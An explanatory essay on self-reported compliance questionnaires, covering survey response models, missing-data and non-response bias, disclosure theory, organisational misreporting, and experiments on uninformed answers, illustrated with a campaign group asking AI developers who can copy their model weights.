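# Self-Reported Compliance When the Respondent Does Not Know the Answer: From National Indices to AI Developers

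## What a compliance questionnaire asks of the organisation that answers it

A compliance questionnaire is a set of questions an organisation answers about itself so that someone else can tell whether it keeps to a rule, promise or standard. Treaty bodies send them to governments to learn how far each state has carried out a convention. Researchers who compile national indices turn ministries' replies into scores. Buyers question suppliers before signing a contract, regulators question the firms they supervise, and campaign groups question companies whose conduct they want to compare in public. A reply can raise a country's ranking, win a contract or prompt an inspection, though many replies are simply filed.

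Senders rely on self-report mostly because the alternatives are expensive or unavailable. They can send the same form to every supplier at once, whereas an inspection requires a team at each site. A treaty body cannot send inspectors into a ministry unless the state lets them in. Weapons makers and AI companies have secrets they will not show outsiders. Often, the evidence also exists only inside the organisation. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that policymakers have limited access to information about how AI developers test their systems and monitor emerging risks.

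Self-attestation is an organisation's own statement that it meets a requirement, which the recipient accepts without an outside check. In an outside assessment, someone other than the organisation judges whether it meets the requirement.

The United States government has used self-attestation when buying software. In September 2022 the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain statements from software producers about how securely they developed their products, and a common form followed in March 2024. The office withdrew the mandate on 23 January 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026). MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements* quotes the office's director as writing that the policy had "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". Agencies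 may still use the form, as Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) explains.

The G7 governments asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, for a way to monitor a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* opened in February 2025 with questions based on the code's 11 actions. In the first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, some questions need a paragraph in reply, such as how the organisation classifies risks, while others need one word, such as whether it uses incident reports to help identify risks. The OECD publishes the replies in full and does not review or verify them. Between 2 October and 19 November 2026 it published 35 replies, from respondents as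 varied as OpenAI, Anthropic, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in Korea.

### The steps behind an answer

Someone inside an organisation has to fill in forms on its behalf, and survey researchers have spent four decades working out what that involves.

In 1984 Roger Tourangeau divided what an individual does to answer a survey question into understanding the question, recalling the relevant facts, making a judgement and selecting a response. His paper, in *Background Papers* by Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues, shows how each operation can fail. Someone asked whether they have seen a doctor in the past two weeks may think the period means this calendar week plus the last one. They may remember two similar visits as one, or recall a visit but misjudge its date. Or they may remember correctly and leave the visit out to avoid embarrassment.

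Businesses answer surveys largely from records, so in 1991 Edwards and Cantor added the forming of a record and the choice between records and memory to the survey response model. In 1998 and 1999, Willimack, Nichols and colleagues at the US Census Bureau visited 30 of the country's largest companies and talked, usually for three hours or more, with the staff who handled government forms. In *A Hybrid Response Process Model for Business Surveys*, published in 2010, Willimack and Nichols concluded that much of what shapes an answer happens before anyone reads the question, and that the answer can still change after the form is complete.

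| Tourangeau: one person | Edwards and Cantor: a business | Willimack and Nichols: a large company |
|---|---|---|
| | Memory or record forms | Memory or record forms |
| | | Company selects the respondent |
| | | Company and respondent set priorities |
| Comprehension | Comprehension | Comprehension |
| | Choice of memory or records | (within retrieval) |
| Retrieval | Retrieval or record look-up | Retrieval from memory and records |
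| Judgement | Judgement | Judgement of adequacy |
| Response | Communication | Communication |
| | | Release |

The researchers picked the 30 companies by hand and asked mainly about numerical data, so the model shows where an answer can go wrong but not how often it does.

### One question, followed through

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and they are most of what a thief would need. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND, an American research organisation, warned that an attacker who obtained them would have a nearly unrestrained ability to abuse the model. It advised AI companies to take immediate steps, including reducing the number of people authorised to access the weights. Suppose a campaign group sends an AI company this question: "How many people can copy your model's weights?"

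Willimack and Nichols found that companies keep data to run the business, satisfy regulators and follow accounting standards, and that data outside those purposes may not exist. Many of the firms they visited had no record of which county each of their sites was in. Weights are easier to track than most secrets because a company can centralise them on secured servers, as RAND observed in a later report. A company that has done this can count the accounts with permission to read the files. But if researchers keep copies on several computing clusters and administrators can grant themselves permission, the company has no list of accounts to count, so nobody there knows the number. This is an example of inability, which means that the respondent lacks the records, skills or methods needed to find the true answer.

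The form must then reach the right person. According to *Standard Definitions for Establishment Surveys* (2025), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a respondent needs authority, capacity and motivation, and often has to act as a "survey manager" who gathers answers from the rest of the organisation. One person tends not to have all three qualities. In the AI company, the policy officer who received the form has the authority to speak for the firm but does not know who can read the files. An infrastructure engineer may know but have no authority to answer. Turnover makes the problem worse, and many of the staff whom Willimack and Nichols met had held their posts for two years or less.

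How hard staff try to answer a request depends on what other work is due. The financial staff in those 30 companies ranked requests from management and investors first, government statistical surveys fifth, and requests from outside government sixth and last. The campaign group's question would fall in that last category. Some companies refused all voluntary surveys. If the AI company could count the accounts in an afternoon but chooses not to, it is withholding, meaning that it knows the answer, or could find it, and does not give it. The term applies whether the company wants to save effort or keep a secret, and it does not imply bad faith.

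Nearly every word of the question needs interpreting. "People" might mean only employees, or also contractors and business partners. OpenAI wrote in October 2023 that it distributed the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models to nobody except its partner Microsoft, a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Under that arrangement, OpenAI would have had to decide whether to count Microsoft's engineers. "Can" might refer to permission or to technical ability, and "your model" to the product on sale or to an unreleased successor. Respondents usually settle such doubts by using the concepts of their own trade. When the accountants whom Willimack and Nichols interviewed were unsure about a term, they assumed it had its accounting definition. A security engineer would probably read "can copy" as "has an account with read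 permission", and report a precise number that answers a narrower question than the campaign group had in mind. Even with the records available and no intent to hide anything, the engineer would give a wrong answer because they misunderstood the question.

Retrieval can fail even where the record exists. The policy officer may not know that the security team keeps an access list, or may know but not be allowed to see it. The data are unavailable to that respondent in either case, on Willimack and Nichols's account. The security team may also refuse to share the list. If the policy officer then truthfully reports that no figure is available, the company appears unable to answer when in fact a colleague withheld the information.

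Next, somebody has to judge whether the information found is good enough. Where records lacked the detail that a form required, the 30 companies estimated rather than leave a blank. One method was to divide revenue among sites in proportion to payroll, sometimes without the Census Bureau's knowledge. A reply of "about 40" to the question about weights could come from a count or from two people agreeing that 40 sounds right, and the form does not distinguish between them.

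Estimates also become fixed when a survey is repeated. For *The Response Process in Recurring Business Surveys*, Bavdaz (2006) visited 28 Slovenian enterprises that took part in a quarterly trade survey, 27 of which had taken part before. Respondents scanned the form for changes, skipped the instructions and copied the method of the previous round. Some reused the same percentages each quarter. Respondents took the statistical office's silence as approval, even of figures they knew to be inaccurate. One respondent recalculated the percentages because of the visit and got significantly different results.

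Communicating the answer means fitting it to the boxes on the form, and a form with space only for a whole number has no room for "38 accounts, plus an unknown number of administrators". The last step is releasing the form. In the large American companies, senior staff commonly checked a completed form against figures the firm had already published, so that outsiders would see a consistent picture. In the Slovenian firms, many respondents signed the form themselves or got a signature from someone who had not checked it. An AI company's lawyers would have reason to scrutinise a number that could embarrass the firm or help someone trying to steal the weights decide whom to bribe, and they might remove it. The American interviews support this expectation only weakly, since the companies did not cite confidentiality as a reason for failing to report. But most of what the Census Bureau wanted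 was already public, whereas companies don't usually publish how many people have access to weights.

### Why different failures look the same

VVSOR's *Glossary* (2020) and most survey research textbooks distinguish unit non-response, where a respondent returns no questionnaire, from item non-response, where it returns the questionnaire but leaves particular questions unanswered. These terms describe how much is missing but not why. The campaign group cannot tell from an empty box whether the company had no access list, the policy officer thought the question concerned only firms that publish their weights, or a lawyer had deleted the number.

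An explicit "don't know" helps less than one might hope. Grönemann (2024), in *How to Reduce Item Nonresponse in Face-to-Face Surveys*, reviewed research on individuals and placed refusals and "don't knows" at different steps. People refuse while editing an answer that they could have given, and say "don't know" when they cannot produce one. Yet a "don't know" may also be a polite refusal, or a way of avoiding effort, and questions that demand more mental effort draw more refusals too. Grönemann therefore treated the two together and proposed that the chance of an evasive non-answer depends on whichever of two quantities is larger:

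P(non-answer) = f( max[ difficulty ÷ (ability × motivation), privacy concerns ] )

The function f has no specified form, so the expression summarises the argument but does not predict a particular rate. Grönemann did not study organisations, but applying the expression to them shows why a blank answer is hard to interpret. Poor records lower ability, low priority lowers motivation, and secrecy raises the privacy term. An outsider who sees only the blank cannot tell which of these caused it. AAPOR's coding rules do not help, because they class a blank form returned by post as an implicit refusal, whatever the reason.

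A confident "yes" is worse, because it gives no one a reason to ask about it. Many questionnaires use yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you restrict who can copy your model's weights?" A policy officer who has never seen the access list may write "yes" because they assume any serious company does. An engineer may write "yes" while thinking of paying customers, who can use the model but cannot download it. Neither of them is concealing anything, unlike a manager who writes "yes" because a written policy exists but knows that last year's contractors still have working accounts.

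Whether a missing answer counts as inability or withholding also depends on how much time and money the organisation has had to create the record. A company that has no access list when first asked for one is unable to answer, but it could build one by the following spring, and if it still has none in the fifth year, the gap begins to look like a decision. Bavdaz found that only one of the 28 Slovenian firms had changed its records with the statistical survey in mind, and that firm was mainly meeting another legal requirement. The others thought estimates were acceptable or the change was not worth the trouble. Whether to call this inability depends on how much work the sender was entitled to expect, which questionnaires seldom state.

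Gaming, which means acting to raise a score without improving what the score is meant to measure, is a separate problem because every answer can still be accurate. A week before the deadline, the AI company might remove read permission from 200 employees who keep the administrator rights to restore it. Fewer accounts would have read permission, but just as many people could still take the weights.

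### Frontier safety frameworks

AI developers also report on themselves in documents where they write both the questions and the answers. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published account of how it will test its most capable AI models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of the frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. They centre on if-then commitments. For instance, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make one of these weapons, the developer will tighten security, limit deployment and monitor use. The "if" is a question the developer asks itself, and the answer depends on whether a suitable test exists, who runs it and who judges the result. In 2025 several developers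 in effect answered "don't know". They could not rule out that further testing would show that a new model had passed a threshold, so they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Some jurisdictions have since attached legal duties to these documents. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether developers keep to their frameworks. They attributed this to most frameworks being new, public information being scarce and the lack of standardised external audits.

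## How missing and mistaken answers distort a measurement

Suppose the campaign group asks nine AI companies the yes-or-no version of its question about model weights, "Do you restrict who can copy your model's weights?" Five reply, and four of them say yes. The group wants to publish a figure for the industry, and the obvious one is 80%. The accuracy of that figure depends on why four companies did not reply and whether the five that did knew the answer.

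### Rubin's three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify missing answers by what affects the chance that an answer is missing. The classification goes back to Donald Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which showed when an analyst can ignore the process that caused the gaps.

Answers are missing completely at random if the chance of a gap has nothing to do with the data. A spam filter that happened to swallow four of the nine emails would have this effect. Answers are missing at random, a confusing name, if the chance of a gap depends only on things the sender can see, such as the size of the company. They are missing not at random if whether an answer is missing depends on what the answer would have been, even after the sender has allowed for everything visible. Write Y for all the data, Y_obs for the part the sender sees and M for the pattern of gaps:

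- Missing completely at random: P(M | Y) = P(M)
- Missing at random: P(M | Y) = P(M | Y_obs)
- Missing not at random: P(M | Y) also depends on the part of Y that the sender cannot see

Researchers do not all define "missing at random" the same way. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that Rubin's condition concerns only the gaps that actually occurred, whereas most later authors apply it to every pattern of gaps that could have occurred, sometimes while citing Rubin for it. If every form comes back complete, the replies always meet Rubin's definition, but they can fail the stronger one because a company with a bad answer might have withheld it.

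The middle category is useful because it allows a correction. Say three of the nine companies are large, and all three replied yes. Only two of the six small ones replied, one yes and one no. If small companies that reply are no different from those that don't, the group can estimate that half of all six restrict access. Adding the three large ones gives six out of nine, or 67% instead of 80%. But if the small companies with the loosest access were the ones that didn't reply, 67% is still too high, and the group couldn't tell from the five replies.

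Knowing whether a company could not answer or chose not to does not tell us which of these categories its missing answer belongs to, or whether the gap is harmful. A company with no list of who can read its weights is unable to answer, but it is also more likely than most to have let access spread, so its answer is missing not at random even though it has withheld nothing. A company that refuses every voluntary survey on principle is withholding, but its refusals may have no connection with how well it guards its weights.

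### The size of the error

Non-response bias is the error that arises because those who answer differ from those who do not. Its formula takes one line of algebra. The mean for everyone is the response rate times the respondents' mean, plus the non-response rate times the non-respondents' mean. Subtracting that from the respondents' mean leaves:

bias = (1 − response rate) × (mean of respondents − mean of non-respondents)

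*Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse* (Groves and Couper, 2002) applies the formula to invented figures for quarterly spending on clothes. Respondents average $201 throughout.

| Response rate | Non-respondents' mean | Error in the respondents' mean |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $228 | $1.35 too low |
| 95% | $501 | $15.00 too low |
| 60% | $228 | $10.80 too low |
| 60% | $501 | $120.00 too low |

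The survey with a 60% response rate and fairly typical non-respondents is less biased than the one with a 95% response rate and very unusual non-respondents, so a high response rate alone does not guarantee an accurate result. Groves and Couper also calculated how many non-respondents a researcher would have to study to test for bias. The number is seven in the worst of the four cases and 20,408 in the mildest. Following up with a few companies that did not respond is therefore worthwhile in exactly those surveys where non-response causes the most bias.

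Such differences occur in real surveys. The National Academies cite a large American health survey in which people who skipped the eye photographs used to study diabetes were 59% more likely to report poor or fair health than respondents to the main survey. The researchers could make that comparison because they had other information about the people who skipped. According to *Tests for evaluating nonresponse bias in surveys*, assessing the bias typically requires either an outside "gold standard" or detailed background data on everyone in the sample, and our campaign group has neither.

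The group can still work out the best and worst cases. The economist Charles Manski takes this approach, and has argued for decades that researchers should establish what the data show before they add assumptions. The true share is 4/9, or 44%, if all four silent companies would have said no, and 8/9, or 89%, if all four would have said yes. Even if every answer the group received is true, the data cannot narrow that range. For a yes-or-no question, the width of the range always equals the non-response rate, which here is 4/9.

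In *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, Horowitz and Manski (1995) applied these worst-case bounds to an American survey of people born between 1957 and 1964. The survey had set out to interview 6,812 people, and in 1991 it had employment data for 5,556, of whom 78% had jobs. The true employment rate could have been anywhere from about 64%, if none of the missing people had jobs, to 82%, if all of them did. Sampling error added only about a percentage point at either end, so a much larger sample with the same response rate would hardly have narrowed the range.

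They then checked the assumption behind the survey's standard weights, which are meant to correct for non-response. The weighted estimate was 79.6%, which would be right only if 87% of the missing people had jobs, a higher rate than among those who answered. Other research on the same survey had found that people who dropped out were less likely to be employed. The weighted figure looked more careful than the raw one, but it assumed a higher employment rate among the missing people when their rate was probably lower.

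The campaign group could narrow its interval by assuming that silent companies are no more likely to restrict access than those that replied. The true share would then be at most 80%, and the lower bound would stay at 44%. The assumption is plausible, but the group cannot test it using the replies, so a careful report would give both intervals.

### When everyone answers

Getting all nine companies to reply would remove non-response bias and could leave the group worse informed. Let k be the share of respondents who know the truth and p the share whose true answer is yes, which for the moment is the same among those who know and those who don't. Respondents who know answer correctly. The rest guess, and say yes with probability g. The group then observes:

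observed yes rate = kp + (1 − k)g

If 30% of companies really restrict access, half of the respondents know whether their company does and answer correctly, and the other half don't know but say yes 80% of the time, the observed rate is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55. The published figure is nearly double the true one, even though every company responded and nobody lied.

The error is (1 − k)(g − p), which has the same form as the non-response formula, with respondents who don't know in place of those who don't reply. The error grows if respondents who don't know the answer also tend to have worse practices. If only 10% of the companies that don't know restrict access, the true share for the whole group drops to 20%, while the observed rate stays at 55%.

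One equation cannot determine three unknowns. An observed 55% fits a group in which everybody knows the answer and 55% comply, but it also fits one in which nobody knows and 55% guess yes. If an outside assessment of a few companies found that k = 0.5 and g = 0.8, the group could calculate the true share as (0.55 − 0.5 × 0.8) ÷ 0.5 = 0.3, or 30%. But the result is sensitive to g, and would fall to 20% if g were 0.9.

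Worst-case bounds can also be calculated for guesses, but they are much wider than the bounds for blanks. If the half that didn't know had left the question blank, the group would have seen yes answers from 15% of all companies and could have placed the true share between 15% and 65%. When that half guesses instead, and the group cannot tell who is guessing, up to half of all the answers may be wrong in either direction, so the true share could be anything from 5% to 100%. Nicoletti, Peracchi and Foliano (2011) derived related bounds for poverty rates in 10 European countries, allowing for missing incomes and for a limited share of people whom the survey puts on the wrong side of the poverty line.

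In this model, better record-keeping can make a yearly questionnaire show a decline that did not happen. Suppose companies start keeping proper records and k rises from 50% to 90%, while access to the weights stays the same. The observed yes rate falls from 55% to 35%. A ranking based on the replies would show the industry getting worse, and a company that expected this would have a reason not to find out its true answer.

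### Why silence might give the answer away

Economists have also studied companies that choose whether to answer, knowing that others will draw conclusions from their choice. In the early 1980s, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, everyone discloses, including those with bad news.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considered a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. Buyers know this and can tell when he is withholding something. In equilibrium they assume the worst about whatever is missing, so his best strategy is to reveal everything.

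Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a course at Stanford, uses student grades to illustrate a process economists call unravelling. Grade averages run evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and each student decides whether to show a transcript. If only students above 3.8 show theirs, an employer who sees no transcript will expect the middle of the remaining range, 2.9. Every student between 2.9 and 3.8 would then do better by showing theirs. Once they do, the employer will expect an average of 2.45 from anyone who shows no transcript, so students between 2.45 and 2.9 will show theirs too. The process continues until only a student at the very bottom has nothing to gain.

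Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, reviewed evidence from health care, education and finance and concluded that unravelling often does not occur in practice. If it worked for compliance questionnaires, the campaign group would need no bounds. It could treat each of the four silent companies as having the worst possible answer, and any company with a better one would write in to say so.

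### Silence from a company that may not know

Milgrom's argument assumes that buyers can verify both the data and the salesman's statement that he has reported everything. Milgrom suggested relaxing this assumption by making the number of pieces of data random and impossible to check, but did not develop the idea. In 1985 Ronald Dye built a model with much the same feature. With some probability, the manager of a firm has no information and cannot prove that. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), by Jung and Kwon, developed the analysis of investors who cannot tell whether a silent manager lacks news or has bad news.

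The result is partial disclosure. Managers with good news report it, while those with bad news stay silent and are mistaken for managers who know nothing, whose firms are average on the whole. In *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, Jiang (2025) describes investors as giving silent firms some "benefit of doubt", which managers with bad news exploit.

How much they can exploit it depends on how common ignorance is, and with simple numbers one can calculate this exactly. Give each company a true score, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let u be the chance that a company does not know its own score, and suppose that companies which do know stay silent below some threshold t. The silent group then has two parts. A share u of all companies is silent through ignorance, with an average score of ½. A further share (1 − u)t knows its score and is hiding it, with an average of t/2.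 Someone who understands this will value silence at the weighted average:

value of silence = [u × ½ + (1 − u)t × t/2] ÷ [u + (1 − u)t]

A company that scores exactly t must be indifferent between reporting t and staying silent, so the value of silence must equal t. Multiplying out gives u(1 − 2t) = (1 − u)t², and the solution between 0 and 1 is:

t = √u ÷ (1 + √u)

The share of companies that stay silent is √u, and a fraction 1 − √u of those companies are hiding a known score.

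| Companies that do not know their score | Informed companies stay silent below | Share of all companies silent | Share of the silent that are withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.414 | 71% | 29% |
| 10% | 0.240 | 32% | 68% |
| 1% | 0.091 | 10% | 90% |

When half the companies can know their scores, a blank is weak evidence against any one of them, because most of the silent companies don't know theirs. When 90% can know, two thirds of the silent companies are hiding a poor score. The score an outsider should assign to a silent company falls with the threshold, from 0.414 to 0.240, and approaches zero as ignorance disappears and the model becomes the same as Milgrom's.

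This makes evidence about what a respondent could know useful to anyone who sends questionnaires, even when the respondent never answers the question itself. The campaign group might first ask whether a company keeps a list of accounts that can read its weights, or point out that three competitors of similar size have published their numbers. Either step makes "we have no figure" harder to believe, so a company with a middling answer is then better off giving it. Jiang similarly predicts that a firm becomes more likely to disclose bad news as its earnings date approaches, because investors assume that it must have the figures by then.

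The model also produces missing data that bias the average upward, because silent companies score lower on average than those that report. With u at 50%, the companies that report have an average score of 0.707, while the average for all companies is 0.5, a gap of 0.207. The non-response formula gives the same result. The silent share of companies is also 0.707, and their average score is 0.414, so the gap is 0.707 × (0.707 − 0.414) = 0.207.

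The model treats u as fixed, but in reality a company that could learn its score can choose not to. Within the model it should always look, because an informed company can still stay silent. With u at 50%, a company that knows its score can expect an average value of 0.586, against 0.414 for one that doesn't. So a company that could easily count its accounts and chooses not to must be worried about something the model leaves out, such as a court later demanding the result. Others can also keep a company uninformed. In Asseyer and Weksler's *Certification Design with Common Values* (2024), a profit-maximising certifier designs its scheme so that some sellers learn the quality of their goods and others don't. The market then gets only partial disclosure.

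### Conditions the disclosure argument depends on

Unravelling requires that nobody can lie, and this is the condition that compliance questionnaires most obviously fail to meet. Smith notes that an audit, a certifier or the risk of a lawsuit may keep disclosures truthful. Dranove and Jin count a seller's own statement as disclosure only if someone independent could verify it. Self-attestation has no such check. If a false "yes" carries no penalty, a company with poor controls can hide them by answering "yes" instead of staying silent. A company that doesn't know the answer can also guess "yes", which Dye's uninformed managers cannot do. Unravelling may therefore put pressure to disclose on companies that face an audit, but none on companies that only fill in a form.

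Disclosure must also be free. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that if reporting carries a cost c, some fully informed firms stay silent. Suppose scores are spread evenly from zero and companies scoring below t stay silent. A silent company is then valued at t/2, the average score of that group. A company scoring exactly t does equally well by reporting or staying silent, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, every company scoring below 0.2 stays silent. If the question is how many people can copy a model's weights, the cost might be that the answer helps a thief. Smith thinks such costs are the more likely explanation for silence whenever managers clearly have the information, as when firms black out parts of contracts they must file with the American securities regulator. A silent company in this model still has a below-average score, but not necessarily a very low one.

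Dye's result depends on uninformed companies being unable to prove their ignorance. If they could, they would distinguish themselves from the companies with bad news, and silence would again be a sign of bad news. A form can partly let respondents prove their ignorance by asking those who answer "don't know" to say which record is missing, but only to the extent that someone can check the explanation.

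The argument also requires everyone to agree on what a good answer is. An AI developer whose model scores high on a test of hacking ability may want investors, but not regulators, to know. Smith describes models in which good news attracts a harmful reaction from someone else, such as a new competitor, and in one of them the firm discloses only moderate results. Readers must also be suspicious enough to mark down a blank. A campaign group that leaves silent companies out of its ranking lets them avoid a low rank by not answering.

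Real managers also volunteer more bad news than the theory allows. Smith cites 2020 work by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that disclosure models could not account for how often companies issue pessimistic forecasts. Managers may do this because they fear lawsuits or want to be known for candour. Smith also doubts that ignorance explains much in that setting, since it is hard to see how a firm could have no useful information about its own earnings. Clinical trials suit Dye's model better, because results arrive at times that outsiders can't predict. The same doubt applies to compliance, where "we don't know" is more believable about some questions than others, so someone has to justify that explanation for each question.

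### Two accounts of how organisations come to misreport

All of these models treat a company as a single person who either knows the answer or doesn't. Sociologists of organisations have described two ways this assumption fails, which lead to different mistakes.

One comes from Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the American space shuttle that broke apart on 28 January 1986 after rubber seals in its booster rockets failed in cold weather. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that NASA had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights and had come to regard the problem as an acceptable risk because its repeated fixes seemed to work. Vaughan calls part of the explanation structural secrecy. Psych Safety's summary of the book describes how the division of labour and the barriers between work groups kept anyone from assembling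 the whole picture. What each group knew was reasonable given its position, and looked damning only after investigators had put it together.

An accident can involve both a mistake and withholding. Vaughan concluded that the launch was a mistake and not misconduct. The official investigation had also found something closer to withholding, because managers went ahead over the objections of a contractor's engineers and did not tell their superiors about the dispute.

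The other account is decoupling. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt policies, offices and procedures partly because outsiders expect them, and keep these separate from daily work so that neither interferes with the other. They argued that organisations also avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap. Nils Brunsson extended the idea in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), arguing that organisations face demands they cannot all meet at once, so they may satisfy some with talk, others with formal decisions and others with action. On this view, a company might publish a strict policy on access to model weights because its researchers are free to ignore it.

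The two accounts predict different patterns of error.

| | Structural secrecy | Decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of errors | Both ways, including safeguards the respondent has never heard of | Almost always flattering |
| Questions most affected | Those that need facts from several teams | Those about daily practice, while answers about written policies are accurate |
| Internal reports | Contain the same errors as public answers | Less flattering than public answers |
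| Staff close to the work | Each know a part | Know that the public answer is wrong |
| Effect of better internal records | Errors shrink | Little change unless outsiders can see the records |

These predictions are tendencies. Bad news may reach the top of an organisation less often than good news, so errors from structural secrecy could also make the organisation look better than it is. The threat of an inspection should improve answers under both accounts, because it gives honest respondents a reason to search and others a reason to stop pretending. Researchers could test the two accounts against each other using, for example, successive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks.

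An average score cannot distinguish guessing from decoupling. In the guessing example, 30% of companies restricted access and 55% said they did. Decoupling produces the same 55% if every company knows the truth and about 36% of those that don't restrict access say they do. The two differ in how often they produce false noes, where a company restricts access but reports that it doesn't. Decoupling produces none, while guessing produces them in 3% of companies (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2), along with false yeses in 28%. A sample of nine companies would probably contain no false noes under either explanation. Comparing self-scores with outside assessments therefore requires many organisations and a separate count of the mistakes in each direction.

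## Experiments on uninformed answers, self-estimates and auditors

The guessing model assumes that respondents who don't know an answer will give one anyway. Survey researchers have tested this by asking people about laws that don't exist. Nobody can know about an invented law, so k, the share of respondents who know, is zero, and everyone who offers a view is uninformed.

### Opinions on invented laws

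In 1980 George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati reported that about a third of the people they asked gave an opinion on a fictitious "Public Affairs Act". Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found a similar share that year for two real pieces of American legislation, on monetary control and agricultural trade, that hardly anyone could have heard of. In both projects the share fell to about one in ten when interviewers added a filter, which explicitly gave people the chance to say they had no opinion. In an example from *Educated Don't Knows*, by the survey researcher Tom W. Smith, the interviewer asked whether people favoured or opposed the law, then added "or do you not have an opinion on that issue?"

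A filter can greatly reduce the share of uninformed answers in a set of replies. Suppose 100 companies receive a question that half of them can't answer. If a third of those 50 answer anyway, 17 of the 67 answers are uninformed, or about a quarter. If a filter cuts the rate from a third to one in ten, only 5 of 55 answers are uninformed. Those two rates come from polls of individuals and could be quite different for companies.

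People's willingness to admit ignorance depends on what they are asked. Smith found that people who had not finished high school typically gave no answer to ordinary questions two to three times as often as people with a college education. But less educated people were more likely to answer questions about the obscure and invented laws. Smith suggested that they confused the law with something real, were more ready to supply a meaning for it, or felt more pressure to hide that they had never heard of it. The difference between the groups disappeared with a filter.

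In Britain, people who said they were interested in politics were the most likely to give opinions on invented issues, more so than the least educated. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, used a face-to-face survey designed to reach ten people in each of 210 parliamentary constituencies. A significant minority gave a view on inventions such as a "Monetary Control Bill". People who knew more about politics were less likely to do so, but interest raised the chance of an answer by more than knowledge lowered it. Interest also had a larger effect when interviewers asked about it before the invented bill, perhaps because people who have just called themselves interested want to sound consistent. Roosmarijn de Geus and Jane Green at Oxford asked people whether they had heard of various new political parties, some of them fictitious, and found that close attention to politics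 did not guarantee an accurate answer (UnHerd, 2021).

The uninformed answers were not random either. Schuman and Presser found that theirs varied with how much confidence people had in the government, whereas the political scientist Philip Converse had compared such answers to a mental coin flip in 1964. Sturgis and Smith concluded that respondents work out what the question probably means and answer in line with their party loyalties and the political arguments of the day. In the guessing model, g therefore varies between respondents. A company that thinks of itself as careful will probably guess "yes" to every question about care, so consistent answers may show only that the company has a settled opinion of itself.

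In a series of experiments, Hippler and Schwarz (1989), in *'No Opinion'-Filters*, found that the more strongly researchers worded a filter offering "don't know", the more people expected difficult questions and doubted that they knew enough to answer them, so people who did hold a general view kept it to themselves. Many polling organisations leave the option out, following work by Jon Krosnick and colleagues in 2002, who found that it encouraged people to skip the effort of thinking. But leaving it out can push people to answer when they have no view. *Estimating Public Opinion from Surveys* (2024) opens with a message from a respondent who had no idea what to say and asked the researchers to treat the answer as "forced and therefore invalid".

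All these experiments questioned members of the public. Some of their findings should hold for organisations, because a person still fills in a company's form, and that person may prefer a plausible answer to admitting ignorance and may mistake an unfamiliar standard for one they know. But a poll respondent has a few seconds and nobody to ask, whereas a policy officer who doesn't know the answer may have weeks to search records and ask colleagues. The incentives differ too. A poll respondent gains nothing by favouring an invented bill over opposing it, but a company may win a contract by answering "yes", so its guesses should lean more towards "yes". Colleagues who check the company's form before its release might catch a guess, or might replace an honest "don't know" with a more presentable answer.

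A sender could measure guessing directly by adding an invented standard to the form and counting how many companies say they follow it. The count would roughly show how often uninformed respondents say "yes", but not how many are uninformed about the real questions. The invented standard would also annoy respondents who realized it was fake.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Compliance forms often ask about effects, such as whether a policy has reduced a risk. An organisation may have excellent records and still not know the answer, because it has never seen what would have happened without the policy. A trial with software developers found that people can be very wrong about such effects, even in their own work.

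*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers recruited through METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The developers worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. They listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and recorded how long they had spent. After the study, they estimated how much AI had changed their working time overall. Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts to predict the result.

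| Source of the figure | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| 34 economics experts' forecast | 39% less |
| 54 machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Measured in the trial | 19% more |

The developers believed that a task taking an hour without AI had taken 48 minutes with it, when it had taken about 71. The confidence interval for the measured increase in time ran from 2% to 39%, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but even a 2% increase contradicts the developers' estimate.

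The developers seem to have been unable to give an accurate answer, not unwilling. METR paid them by the hour, so they had nothing obvious to gain from a flattering answer. They did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never saw the comparison they were estimating. They could predict fairly well which tasks would take long, with a correlation between forecast and actual times of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. But they misjudged the difference AI made. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have felt like working faster.

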